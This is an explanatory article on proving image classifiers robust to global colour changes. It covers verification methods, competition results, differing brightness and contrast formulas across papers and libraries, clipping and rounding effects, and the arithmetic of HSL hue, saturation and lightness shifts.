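# Certifying image classifiers against changes of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness

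## What a robustness certificate says about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the 43 kinds of German road sign. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in a stated set, usually one photograph and all versions of it that differ by some small amount. Most research on certificates concerns sets in which each pixel can change slightly, independently of the others. Changes in lighting or camera settings seldom affect a picture that way. A passing cloud or an automatic exposure setting shifts the whole image at once, and one or two numbers can describe the shift, such as an amount of brightness, a factor of contrast or an angle of hue. Certificates for such colour changes rely largely on methods first developed for independent pixel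 noise.

### Scores and the margin

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three numbers, which give the strength of its red, green and blue light (RGB). Image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers who work on certification divide them by 255, so that 0 means no light and 1 means full light. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 values.

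The classifier is a function from this list to one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, treat certification as a minimisation problem: find the smallest margin over the whole set and check that it is positive. Write c for the class that the classifier predicts on the original image, f_i(x) for the score of class i on image x, and S for the set. The classifier is robust on S when

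min over x in S of [ f_c(x) − max over i ≠ c of f_i(x) ] > 0.

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's label for an image stays the same over a stated set of changes, but not that the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image "frog" is robust in this sense on all of them. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps labelling the same way over the stated set.

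Testing cannot settle the question because S is too large. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move one step of 1/255 up or down, there are 3^3072 possible images, a number with 1,466 digits. The mathematical version of the problem also allows fractional steps, so robustness becomes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a claim about a continuum of points, many of which are not natural images.

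A classifier with two grey pixels, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to work through by hand. It has one ReLU neuron, a unit that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by 0:

z = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score of class A = x₁

score of class B = z + 0.25

On the image x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the neuron outputs 0, class A scores 0.5 and class B scores 0.25, so the classifier picks A with a margin of 0.25. For any image, the margin of A over B is x₁ − z − 0.25.

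### The L-infinity ball

The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. Each value can change independently, so for the two-pixel image the ball is a square. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that an attacker can alter every pixel by up to ε.

The choice goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which argues that because an image with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the full range, a classifier should not respond to a change in which every element is smaller than that. The paper also shows how small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the most harmful change in the ball moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of average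 size 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the score shifts by about 1.2, although no value moves by more than one step.

The L-infinity ball is also convenient because it is a box, with one interval per pixel value, and the proof methods that need the least computation start from such a box. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made a precise "attack model" the first step towards any guarantee and gave the L-infinity ball as its example. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) called it the most commonly used setting. Typical radii are 1/255 to 8/255 for colour photographs. For MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits, they go up to 0.3. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey.

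A certificate for the L-infinity ball guarantees little outside it. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) examined networks trained for provable L-infinity robustness on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. It computed guarantees for them in the L2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. For every network, the proven upper limit on the share of test images that could be misclassified was above 99%. Attacks in the L2 ball often failed, so many of these images may have been safe even though the guarantee did not cover them.

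### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches the set for an image that the classifier gets wrong, usually by following the slope of the margin downhill. Finding one shows that the classifier is not robust at that radius, which puts an upper limit on the robust range. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate gives a proven lower limit on the range. In the two-pixel case, an attacker who tries x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.5 finds that A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.25. One value has moved by 0.3, so the classifier is not robust at radius 0.3. Whether it is robust at radius 0.2 remains open until someone proves it either way.

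Programs that attempt such proofs are called verifiers. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sound verifiers from complete ones. A verifier is sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it can certify every case that really is robust. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "don't know", either because the image is fragile or because the proof method is too crude to certify a robust one. Many published figures for certified accuracy come from incomplete verifiers, so they are lower bounds on the network's robustness.

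Complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete verifiers that Li and colleagues survey all need exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues also mention two research groups who found that rounding errors in computer arithmetic made some complete verifiers unsound, and that an adversary could exploit this.

### Bound propagation on two pixels

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits on the values inside the network that hold for every input in the set. In the two-pixel classifier at radius 0.1, x₁ and x₂ each range from 0.4 to 0.6.

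The version that needs the least computation keeps one interval for each neuron. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so after the ReLU, z lies between 0 and 0.2. The margin x₁ − z − 0.25 is then at least 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and a negative lower bound certifies nothing. The interval for z doesn't record which pixel values produced it, so the calculation pairs the lowest x₁ with the highest z. No image has both, because z only reaches 0.2 when x₁ is 0.6.

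Linear bounds keep that information. For each neuron the verifier stores a linear function of the inputs that lies below the neuron's value and another that lies above it. Between −0.2 and 0.2 the graph of the ReLU runs under the straight line from (−0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), which gives

z ≤ 0.5 (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1.

Put into the margin, this becomes

x₁ − z − 0.25 ≥ 0.5 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ − 0.35.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.05. Since this minimum is positive, the classifier outputs A on the entire square.

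The true minimum is higher still, at 0.15. A complete verifier can find it by branch and bound, which treats the two states of a neuron as separate cases. If x₁ is below x₂, then z = 0 and the margin is x₁ − 0.25, which is at least 0.15. Otherwise z = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is x₂ − 0.25, which is also at least 0.15. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is why complete verification can take exponential time.

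Repeating the calculation for a general radius shows that interval bounds certify this classifier for radii below 0.083 and linear bounds for radii below 0.125, while the classifier is robust for every radius below 0.25. Gaps of this size are normal. According to Li and colleagues, even the tightest linear method that treats neurons one at a time usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete verifier does. In deep networks, the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Researchers compensate by training networks so that their bounds stay tight, but a network trained for one proof method often does badly under another.

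### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a statistical alternative that works with any architecture because it doesn't analyse the inside of the network. It runs the network on many randomly changed copies of the input and takes the majority vote as the answer. If one class wins clearly, a slightly different input must have the same winner, because its random copies largely overlap with those of the original. The vote comes from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, often 99.9%, and it applies to the voting procedure rather than to a single run of the network. In results up to August 2022, Li and colleagues found no other approach that gave useful certificates on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. Smoothing needs many runs per prediction and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. It is also poorly suited to L-infinity balls, the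 set the field uses most, because the certified radius for them shrinks as images get larger.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual contest gives the best view of current deterministic verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks contained 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, an input set, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample. A deliberately simple entry, which tried an attack and then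 linear bounds without branching, produced 544 proofs. Some of that difference arose because the organisers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain linear bounds can solve.

The networks in the contest ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Tools now routinely handle moderate-sized convolutional networks, the standard design for images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the winner settled 160 of 200 problems for networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It also proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest image network in the contest, although in some of these only a single pixel could vary. Two small vision transformers, with two or three layers each, were harder, and the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. No tool proved any property of the road-sign networks, whose weights were only +1 and −1.

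Requiring a certificate still lowers accuracy. In one benchmark, a convolutional network trained for certification on CIFAR-10 labels 83.54% of test images correctly, and its certified accuracy at radius 2/255 is 66.04%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer on another 6.58%. A network of the same design, trained for radius 8/255, labels 57.19% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at that radius.

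The contest also checks soundness, though imperfectly. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, and eight of the thirteen tools incurred at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. A false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed the images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Because ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, its perfect score is somewhat suspect.

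Most of the input sets for images are L-infinity balls or other boxes of independent intervals. None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a change of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness; seven further benchmarks have no description yet. A few use somewhat similar changes. In one, a generative network shears handwritten digits. Another starts from tiny camera movements but converts them into separate limits for each of 5,376 pixel values, so the verifier receives an ordinary box. The closest is a benchmark that makes old problems harder and takes some of them from a set called Cifar Bias Field. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes that set, in which 16 parameters control a change of the whole image and extra layers in front of the classifier apply it.

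Some papers outside the contest do cover colour changes. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) encodes brightness and contrast as an added input layer so that existing verifiers can handle them. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) combines contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% with rotations of up to 2 degrees on MNIST digits. It divides each of the three ranges into 4 to 10 parts. With 10 parts each, a single image requires 1,000 separate proofs.

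## Brightness and contrast as arithmetic on pixel values

The meaning of a 10% contrast change or a 1% brightness change depends on the formula. Researchers and image libraries use several, and the same word can refer to different operations in two papers or even within one library.

Pixel values here range from 0 to 1. A brightness change adds the same number b to every value in the image, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor, 1 + c. Each change has no effect when its parameter, b or c, is 0. Brightness in this sense differs from lightness, which is one of the three HSL coordinates and has its own formula.

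Multiplying pixel values changes contrast because it scales the gap between any two of them by the same factor. With a factor of 1.4, pixels at 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.28 and 0.42, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.14. The whole image also gets lighter, and some definitions of contrast correct for that.

For a given photograph every x is a fixed number, and only b and c vary. The changed value is

(1 + c) x + b = x + c·x + b,

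which is linear in the parameters. The image at b = 0.2 lies exactly halfway between the images at b = 0 and b = 0.4. Under a contrast change, light pixels move faster than dark ones: when c rises from 0 to 0.1, a pixel at 0.9 gains 0.09 and a pixel at 0.1 gains only 0.01. The linear bounds that many verifiers use can represent such a change exactly, as long as no value passes 0 or 1.

### Competing definitions

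Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, combine the two operations and clip the result, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1:

clip((1 + c) x + b), where clip(v) = min(max(v, 0), 1).

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, a paper on randomized smoothing, add first and multiply afterwards. Their formula has no clipping step:

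e^k (x + b).

Writing the contrast factor as e^k keeps it positive for every k and makes repeated changes easy to combine, because a factor of e^k followed by e^j gives e^(k+j). Percentage changes don't add this way, so raising the contrast by 40% and then lowering it by 40% leaves a factor of 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 rather than 1.

The libraries that researchers use to alter images follow other conventions. Torchvision, the image library of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, changes brightness by multiplying. According to PyTorch's *adjust_brightness*, a factor of 0 gives a black image, 1 gives the original and 2 doubles the brightness. That is the operation Mohapatra and colleagues use for contrast. In PyTorch's *adjust_contrast*, by comparison, a factor of 0 gives a solid grey image. The formula, which appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, is

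f·x + (1 − f)·m,

where f is the factor and m is the mean of the image's greyscale version. With f above 1, values above the mean rise and values below it fall, so the image gets no lighter on average until clipping sets in.

Implementations that centre contrast changes on the mean define it in two ways. Torchvision weights red by 0.2989, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114 before averaging. *Learning Color Space Adaptation from Synthetic to Real Images of Cirrus Clouds* (Lyu and Chen, 2018) takes the plain average of all pixel values. A pure green image has a mean of 0.587 by torchvision's weights and 0.333 by the plain average. NVIDIA's image-loading library DALI instead centres contrast changes on a fixed value, 0.5 by default. The same DALI function has two brightness parameters, one that multiplies pixel values and one that adds to them.

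Lyu and Chen, who wanted computer-generated clouds to look more like photographs, also define brightness unusually. Their parameter a runs from −1 to 1. Positive values blend the image towards white, x → (1 − a) x + a, and negative values blend it towards black, x → (1 + a) x. The result stays between 0 and 1.

Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, offers two versions each of brightness and contrast. Kornia's *Adjustment* lists one brightness function that adds to pixel values and one that multiplies them, along with one contrast function that multiplies pixel values and one that blends them with the mean grey level. The multiplying versions of brightness and contrast do the same thing.

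Gamma correction replaces each pixel value x with x^g. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, point out that the effect looks like a change of brightness to the human eye. Exponents below 1 lighten the image and exponents above 1 darken it. Black and white do not change, because 0^g = 0 and 1^g = 1 for any positive g, and no value needs clipping. Two corrections in a row multiply their exponents, since (x^g)^h = x^(gh).

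The table applies these definitions to an image of three grey pixels with values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whose mean is 0.5. An arrow marks a value that clipping changes.

| Definition | Setting | Formula for x | Dark (0.1) | Middle (0.5) | Light (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness by addition | b = 0.3 | x + 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 → 1 |
| Contrast (or torchvision's brightness) by multiplication | factor 1.4 | 1.4x | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.26 → 1 |
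| Mohapatra and colleagues | c = 0.4, b = 0.1 | 1.4x + 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.36 → 1 |
| Li and colleagues | k = ln 1.4, b = 0.1 | 1.4x + 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Contrast about the mean | factor 1.4 | 1.4x − 0.2 | −0.06 → 0 | 0.50 | 1.06 → 1 |
| Lyu and Chen, brightness | a = 0.4 | 0.6x + 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Gamma correction | g = 0.7 | x^0.7 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

### Converting between them

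Before clipping, every formula in the table except gamma correction is a straight line s·x + o, with slope s and offset o. Two settings describe the same change when they have the same slope and offset.

In the formula of Li and colleagues, e^k (x + b), the slope is e^k and the offset is e^k·b, because they add b before multiplying. With k = ln 1.4 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 1.4x + 0.14. Mohapatra and colleagues would call this a brightness change of 0.14, so "a brightness of 0.1" means different things in the two papers. The difference of 0.04 is about 10/255, which is more than 8/255, the largest radius that researchers usually certify for colour photographs. In the other direction, the c and b of Mohapatra and colleagues correspond to k = ln(1 + c) and a brightness of b/(1 + c) in the formula of Li and colleagues.

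Adjusting contrast about the mean m has slope f and offset (1 − f)·m. The mean varies between photographs but is constant for any one of them, so the change is still linear in f.

Gamma correction cannot be reproduced by a straight line. It keeps black at 0 and white at 1, and the only line that does so is y = x, which changes nothing. An exponent of 0.7 raises the three pixels in the table by about 0.10, 0.12 and 0.03, and no choice of b and c produces all three changes.

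The meaning of a percentage also depends on the operation. If brightness is changed by addition, 40% means 0.4 of the full scale, or 102 of the 255 steps, so a dark pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.5. If it is changed by multiplication, 40% means 40% of the pixel's own value, so the same pixel rises only to 0.14.

A certificate covers a range of parameters, and a range is harder to convert between notations than a single setting. Li and colleagues describe the ranges in their results by the b and c of (1 + c) x + b, but the certification procedure in their appendix uses ranges of k and b in e^k (x + b). Suppose both parameters may vary by 40%. In the notation with c, the slope runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and the offset from −0.4 to 0.4, whatever the slope. If k instead runs from −ln 1.4 to ln 1.4 and b from −0.4 to 0.4, the slope only goes down to 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The offset can then reach 0.56 when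 the slope is 1.4, but only 0.29 when the slope is 0.71.

Neither set contains the other, so a certificate for one doesn't cover the other. To cover everything in the c notation, k would have to run from −0.51 to 0.51 and b from −0.67 to 0.67.

The two-parameter range of Mohapatra and colleagues covers several of the other definitions. If c and b both lie between −0.4 and 0.4, the range includes torchvision's brightness for factors from 0.6 to 1.4, where the offset is 0. It also includes contrast about the mean for the same factors, because the offset (1 − f)·m is at most 0.4 in absolute value when m lies between 0 and 1. Lyu and Chen's brightness is included for a between −0.4 and 0.4. One certificate over this range therefore covers all of these cases, provided that clipping happens only once, at the end.

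### A recent study without a formula

Authors still leave these choices unspecified. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models against several kinds of altered pictures, including some with random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. They write that they used Kornia and drew the strength of these changes uniformly "within predefined bounds", but they give no formula and no bounds.

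Knowing which library was used isn't enough to identify the formula. Kornia's *2D intensity transforms* documents three random transformations that change brightness. RandomBrightness and ColorJiggle add the factor minus 1 to each pixel value, while ColorJitter multiplies each value by the factor, as torchvision does. With a factor of 1.4, a pixel at 0.5 becomes 0.9 under the first rule and 0.7 under the second. For contrast, ColorJiggle multiplies the raw values, while ColorJitter blends them with the mean. Given the same settings and random seed, ColorJiggle and ColorJitter draw the same factors but produce different images.

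The missing formula has little effect on the study's own comparisons if every model was tested on the same changes. But without it, readers can't compare the results with a certificate for, say, b between −0.4 and 0.4, because they can't tell whether the test images fall inside that range.

### Clipping

Under a brightness change b, a pixel value x becomes x + b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. It stays at 1 once b reaches 1 − x and at 0 once b falls to −x. A pixel at 0.9 therefore stops rising at b = 0.1, while a pixel at 0.1 rises until b = 0.9. Changing contrast by multiplication can only clip values at the top, when the factor exceeds 1/x, which is about 1.11 for a pixel at 0.9 and 2 for a pixel at 0.5.

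Once some pixels reach their limit and stop changing, the image no longer follows a single straight line as b changes. For the three-pixel image, b = 0 gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) and b = 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.9, 1.0). The point halfway between them is (0.3, 0.7, 0.95), but the image at b = 0.2 is (0.3, 0.7, 1.0). Mohapatra and colleagues account for the points where pixels stop changing in their formula. They describe an earlier verifier, by Wang and colleagues, as treating brightness and contrast as purely linear.

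Clipping also destroys information. Adding 0.3 to a pixel at 0.9 gives 1.2, which clips to 1.0, and subtracting 0.3 again gives 0.7. Every other value from 0.7 upwards also ends up at 0.7, so the faint texture of a white cloud would become a flat patch that no later step could restore. Lyu and Chen's blend towards white loses no information. With a = 0.4, subtracting 0.4 from the blended value and dividing by 0.6 recovers the original exactly.

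Clipping is irreversible, so the result depends on how often a program clips. By default, Kornia's functions for contrast and brightness each clip their own output. Multiplying a pixel at 0.9 by 1.4 gives 1.0 after clipping, and adding −0.3 then gives 0.7. The formula of Mohapatra and colleagues clips only at the end, so it gives 1.26 − 0.3 = 0.96. A certificate for that formula may therefore not cover images that a two-step program produces with the same settings. Smoothing proofs for colour changes rely on two changes in a row being equivalent to a single one, and clipping breaks this rule.

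### Rounding to 8 bits

When a program saves a changed image as an ordinary 8-bit file, each value must become one of the 256 levels from 0 to 255. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rounding is almost harmless for brightness by addition. The original levels are whole numbers, so a shift of b = 0.25, or 63.75 steps, rounds to 64 steps for every pixel that doesn't clip. The saved image is the same as for b = 64/255, so a certificate covers it if its range includes that value. Exact ties are a small exception. For example, a shift of b = 0.1 is 25.5 steps, and under the common rule that rounds ties to the even number, levels 10 and 11 both become 36. Rounding also leaves only finitely many distinct images, sometimes few enough to check one by one.

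Rounding is more of a problem for contrast than for brightness, because the rounding error differs from pixel to pixel. Under a factor of 1.4, levels 1, 2 and 3 become 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, which round to 1, 3 and 4. These levels are no longer evenly spaced, so no slope and offset can produce them exactly from the originals. The saved image therefore lies slightly outside the set that the formula describes, and a certificate for the exact formula doesn't strictly apply to it unless the proof also allows each value to be off by up to half a step.

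Some software drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level. PyTorch's torchvision code does this when it changes the brightness or contrast of an 8-bit image, so level 127 times 1.4, which is 177.8, becomes 177. If the same image is stored as decimal numbers between 0 and 1, the function keeps the fraction, and the classifier receives a slightly different image. Clipping causes a much larger loss than rounding in this example, because a factor of 1.4 sends all 73 levels from 183 upwards to 255, while levels 0 to 182 stay distinct.

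Gamma correction loses detail at the dark end. An exponent of 2 turns level 11 into 121/255, or 0.47, which rounds to 0. The twelve darkest levels, 0 to 11, all become black, and the inverse exponent of 0.5 cannot separate them again. Muravev and Petiushko call a setting "idealized" if it ignores such rounding errors and "realistic" if it includes them, and observe that other researchers usually work in the idealized setting.

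Muravev and Petiushko also measured the error by comparing two gamma corrections in a row, with conversion to 8 bits, against the single correction that should equal them. When one exponent was between 0.86 and 1.15 and the other was drawn at random, the Euclidean length of the difference stayed below 0.18 in 90% of cases. When the first exponent was between 0.71 and 1.33, the limit was 0.22. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, these limits amount to roughly one step of 1/255 per value. They judged the error usually too big to ignore, and certified accuracy fell markedly when they allowed for it, partly because the extra computation forced them to use fewer random samples.

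## Hue, saturation and lightness as movements in a colour space

Changes of brightness and contrast apply the same rule to every red, green and blue value in an image. Hue, saturation and lightness describe how a pixel's three values relate to each other. To change one of them, a program converts each pixel from RGB to HSL, alters a single HSL coordinate and converts back. One parameter still controls the change across the whole image, but pixels of different colours move in different directions in RGB space.

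HSL and the related HSV date from the same computer graphics conference in August 1978. Smith (1978), in *Color Gamut Transform Pairs*, presented HSV, which painting programs at the research centre Xerox PARC had already used for four years. Most people find it hard to guess which amounts of red, green and blue light make pink or brown. Smith's coordinates instead imitate the way painters mix white, black or grey into a pure pigment. HSL comes from Joblove and Greenberg (1978), in *Color spaces for computer graphics*, which Lilley (2022), writing for the web standards body W3C, names as its original definition. Smith's paper also has a model labelled HSL, but its L is a weighted average of the red, green and blue values, so its formulas don't match today's HSL.

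### From RGB to HSL and back

The conversion starts from the pixel's largest value M and its smallest value m. Their difference, C = M − m, is the chroma. Lightness and saturation are

l = (M + m) / 2

s = C / (1 − |2l − 1|)

and the hue depends on which colour has the largest value:

h = (G − B) / C if red is largest (plus 6 if the result is negative)

h = 2 + (B − R) / C if green is largest

h = 4 + (R − G) / C if blue is largest.

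Hue is usually an angle on the colour wheel, but Mohapatra and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees. Red is at 0, yellow at 1, green at 2, cyan at 3, blue at 4, magenta at 5, and red again at 6.

The denominator in the formula for s is the largest chroma that a pixel of lightness l can have. At l = 0.5, one value can be 1 while another is 0, so the limit is 1. At l = 0.9, no value can exceed 1, so the smallest must be at least 0.8 and the limit is 0.2. Dividing by the limit lets s range from 0 to 1 at every lightness, so every combination of h, s and l is a colour that a screen can show. It also means that very dark and very light pixels can have a high s even when they look almost colourless.

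The brownish orange pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a largest value of 0.8 and a smallest of 0.2, so C = 0.6 and l = 0.5. The maximum chroma at this lightness is 1, so s = 0.6. Red is largest, so h = (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1/3, or 20 degrees.

To convert back, a program computes the chroma C = (1 − |2l − 1|)·s and the smallest value m = l − C/2. Each of the three values is then m plus C times an entry from this table, where V = 1 − |(h mod 2) − 1| and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2.

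| Hue | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | V | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | V | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | V |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | V | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | V | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0 | V |

For the orange pixel, C = 0.6, m = 0.2 and V = 1/3. Red is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, green is 0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0.4 and blue is 0.2, as before.

### Shifting the hue

A hue change adds the same t to every pixel's hue, wrapping around at 6. Saturation and lightness stay fixed, and so do the pixel's largest and smallest channel values, M and m, which depend only on those two. At any hue, one channel equals M, another equals m, and the third moves between them as the hue changes.

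Setting t = 1 moves the hue of the orange pixel from 1/3 to 4/3. Green first rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while red and blue stay constant. At t = 2/3 green equals red, and the pixel is the yellow (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). Red then falls, and at t = 1 the pixel is the yellowish green (0.6, 0.8, 0.2).

The path therefore has a corner at (0.8, 0.8, 0.2). Changes of brightness and contrast move a pixel along a straight line as long as nothing clips, but a hue change doesn't. The midpoint of the straight line from the start to the end of this path is (0.7, 0.6, 0.2), while the pixel at t = 0.5 is (0.8, 0.7, 0.2). Over a full turn each pixel passes six corners, and pixels with different hues reach them at different values of t. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so the path of the image can bend in up to 6,144 places. The path is straight between the bends, so a small layer of ReLU neurons can reproduce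 the change exactly.

Adding 2 to the hue moves each value to the next colour channel, so (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). Adding 3, which is half a turn, replaces every value x with 2l − x and turns the original colour into (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), a blue. Adding 6 returns the original. A shift by −t undoes a shift by t, so a hue shift loses no information apart from rounding.

A hue change alters how light the pixel looks, even though its HSL lightness stays at 0.5. Torchvision's weights for red, green and blue turn the orange pixel into a grey of 0.50 and the yellowish green one into a grey of 0.67. The hue change would therefore affect even a classifier whose only input was a greyscale copy of the photograph.

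### Adding to the saturation

A saturation change adds t to s and limits the result s′ to the range from 0 to 1. Hue and lightness stay fixed. Each of the pixel's three values x becomes

l + (x − l) · s′/s.

This moves the pixel directly away from the grey (l, l, l), or towards it if t is negative. With t = 0.2, the orange pixel's saturation rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the distances of its values from 0.5 grow by a third, giving (0.9, 0.367, 0.1).

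At t = 0.4 the saturation reaches 1 and the pixel stops at (1, 0.333, 0). At t = −0.6 the saturation reaches 0 and the pixel stops at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The limits on s′ keep all three values between 0 and 1, so nothing needs clipping afterwards, but they still lose information. Once a program has stored the pixel as grey, adding 0.6 to the saturation can't restore the hue.

How far a pixel moves depends on its lightness and hardly at all on how colourful it was. Its largest channel value rises by t/2 times the limit on chroma, and its smallest falls by the same amount, until s′ reaches 1. At lightness 0.5 and t = 0.2, both values change by 0.1, whether the pixel is pale or vivid.

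### Adding to the lightness

The third change adds t to l, again limits the result l′ to between 0 and 1, and keeps hue and saturation fixed. Chroma cannot stay fixed as well, because its limit depends on the lightness. The formula is

x → l′ + (x − l) · (1 − |2l′ − 1|) / (1 − |2l − 1|).

With t = 0.2 the orange pixel moves to lightness 0.7, where the limit on chroma is 0.6. The distance of each channel value from the pixel's lightness shrinks to 60% of what it was, giving (0.88, 0.64, 0.52). A brightness change of 0.2 would give (1.0, 0.6, 0.4).

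Both results have a lightness of 0.7. Brightness by addition keeps the chroma at 0.6, the maximum at this lightness, so the saturation rises to 1. The lightness change keeps the saturation at 0.6 and reduces the chroma to 0.36, which makes the colour paler.

| Change | Red, green, blue | h | s | l | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hue +1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | 4/3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
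| Saturation +0.2 | (0.9, 0.367, 0.1) | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Lightness +0.2 | (0.88, 0.64, 0.52) | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Brightness +0.2 | (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1/3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The lightness formula reduces to two operations from the previous section. While the lightness stays at or above 0.5, changing it blends the pixel with white. A lightness change of +0.2 turns the orange pixel x into 0.6x + 0.4, which is Lyu and Chen's brightness with a = 0.4. While the lightness stays at or below 0.5, changing it multiplies all three values by l′/l, so a change of −0.2 turns the orange pixel into 0.6x, or (0.48, 0.24, 0.12). As lightness increases from 0 to 1, a pixel moves in a straight line from black to its version at lightness 0.5, then along another straight line to white.

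The amount of blending varies from pixel to pixel, however. Raising the lightness by 0.2 blends a pixel of lightness 0.5 with 40% white and a pixel of lightness 0.6 with 50%, and it turns every pixel at 0.8 or above white. No single slope and offset describes this for a whole photograph, so a certificate for a range of brightness and contrast doesn't in general cover changes of lightness. Greyscale images are an exception because they have no chroma to shrink, so adding to their lightness is the same as adding to their brightness.

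### Pixels with no hue

The formula for hue divides by the chroma, which is 0 for a grey pixel. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for example, it gives 0/0. The saturation change also gives 0/0 for a grey pixel, because it divides x − l by s and both are 0. The lightness change works for most greys but is undefined at black and white, where its denominator 1 − |2l − 1| is 0.

The hue a program assigns to a grey pixel doesn't matter when the hue is changed, because the conversion back multiplies it by a chroma of 0 and the pixel stays grey. When the saturation is changed, the assigned hue determines the result, and software follows several conventions for choosing it.

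The simplest option is to treat 0/0 as 0. A grey pixel then stays grey however much saturation the program adds. Adding a tiny number to each denominator has the same effect in the saturation formula above, since 0 divided by a tiny number is 0. Kornia adds such a number when converting from RGB to HSV, 0.00000001 by default.

Python's standard library returns saturation 0 and hue 0, which is red, for any grey. If a program converts (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) this way, adds 0.3 to the saturation and converts back, it gets (0.65, 0.35, 0.35), a dull red. The Design Tokens Community Group's *Design Tokens Color Module 2025.10* (2025), a specification for describing colours in design software, notes that a grey stored with hue 0 may likewise behave as a faded red when a program blends it with another colour. The specification therefore uses a special value, "none", for a missing hue.

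Smith noticed the difficulty in 1978 and recommended keeping the hue from the previous conversion. This works for a painter who drags a slider through grey and out again. But if a program converts a photograph pixel by pixel, a grey pixel would take its hue from the pixel converted before it, so the result would depend on the order of processing.

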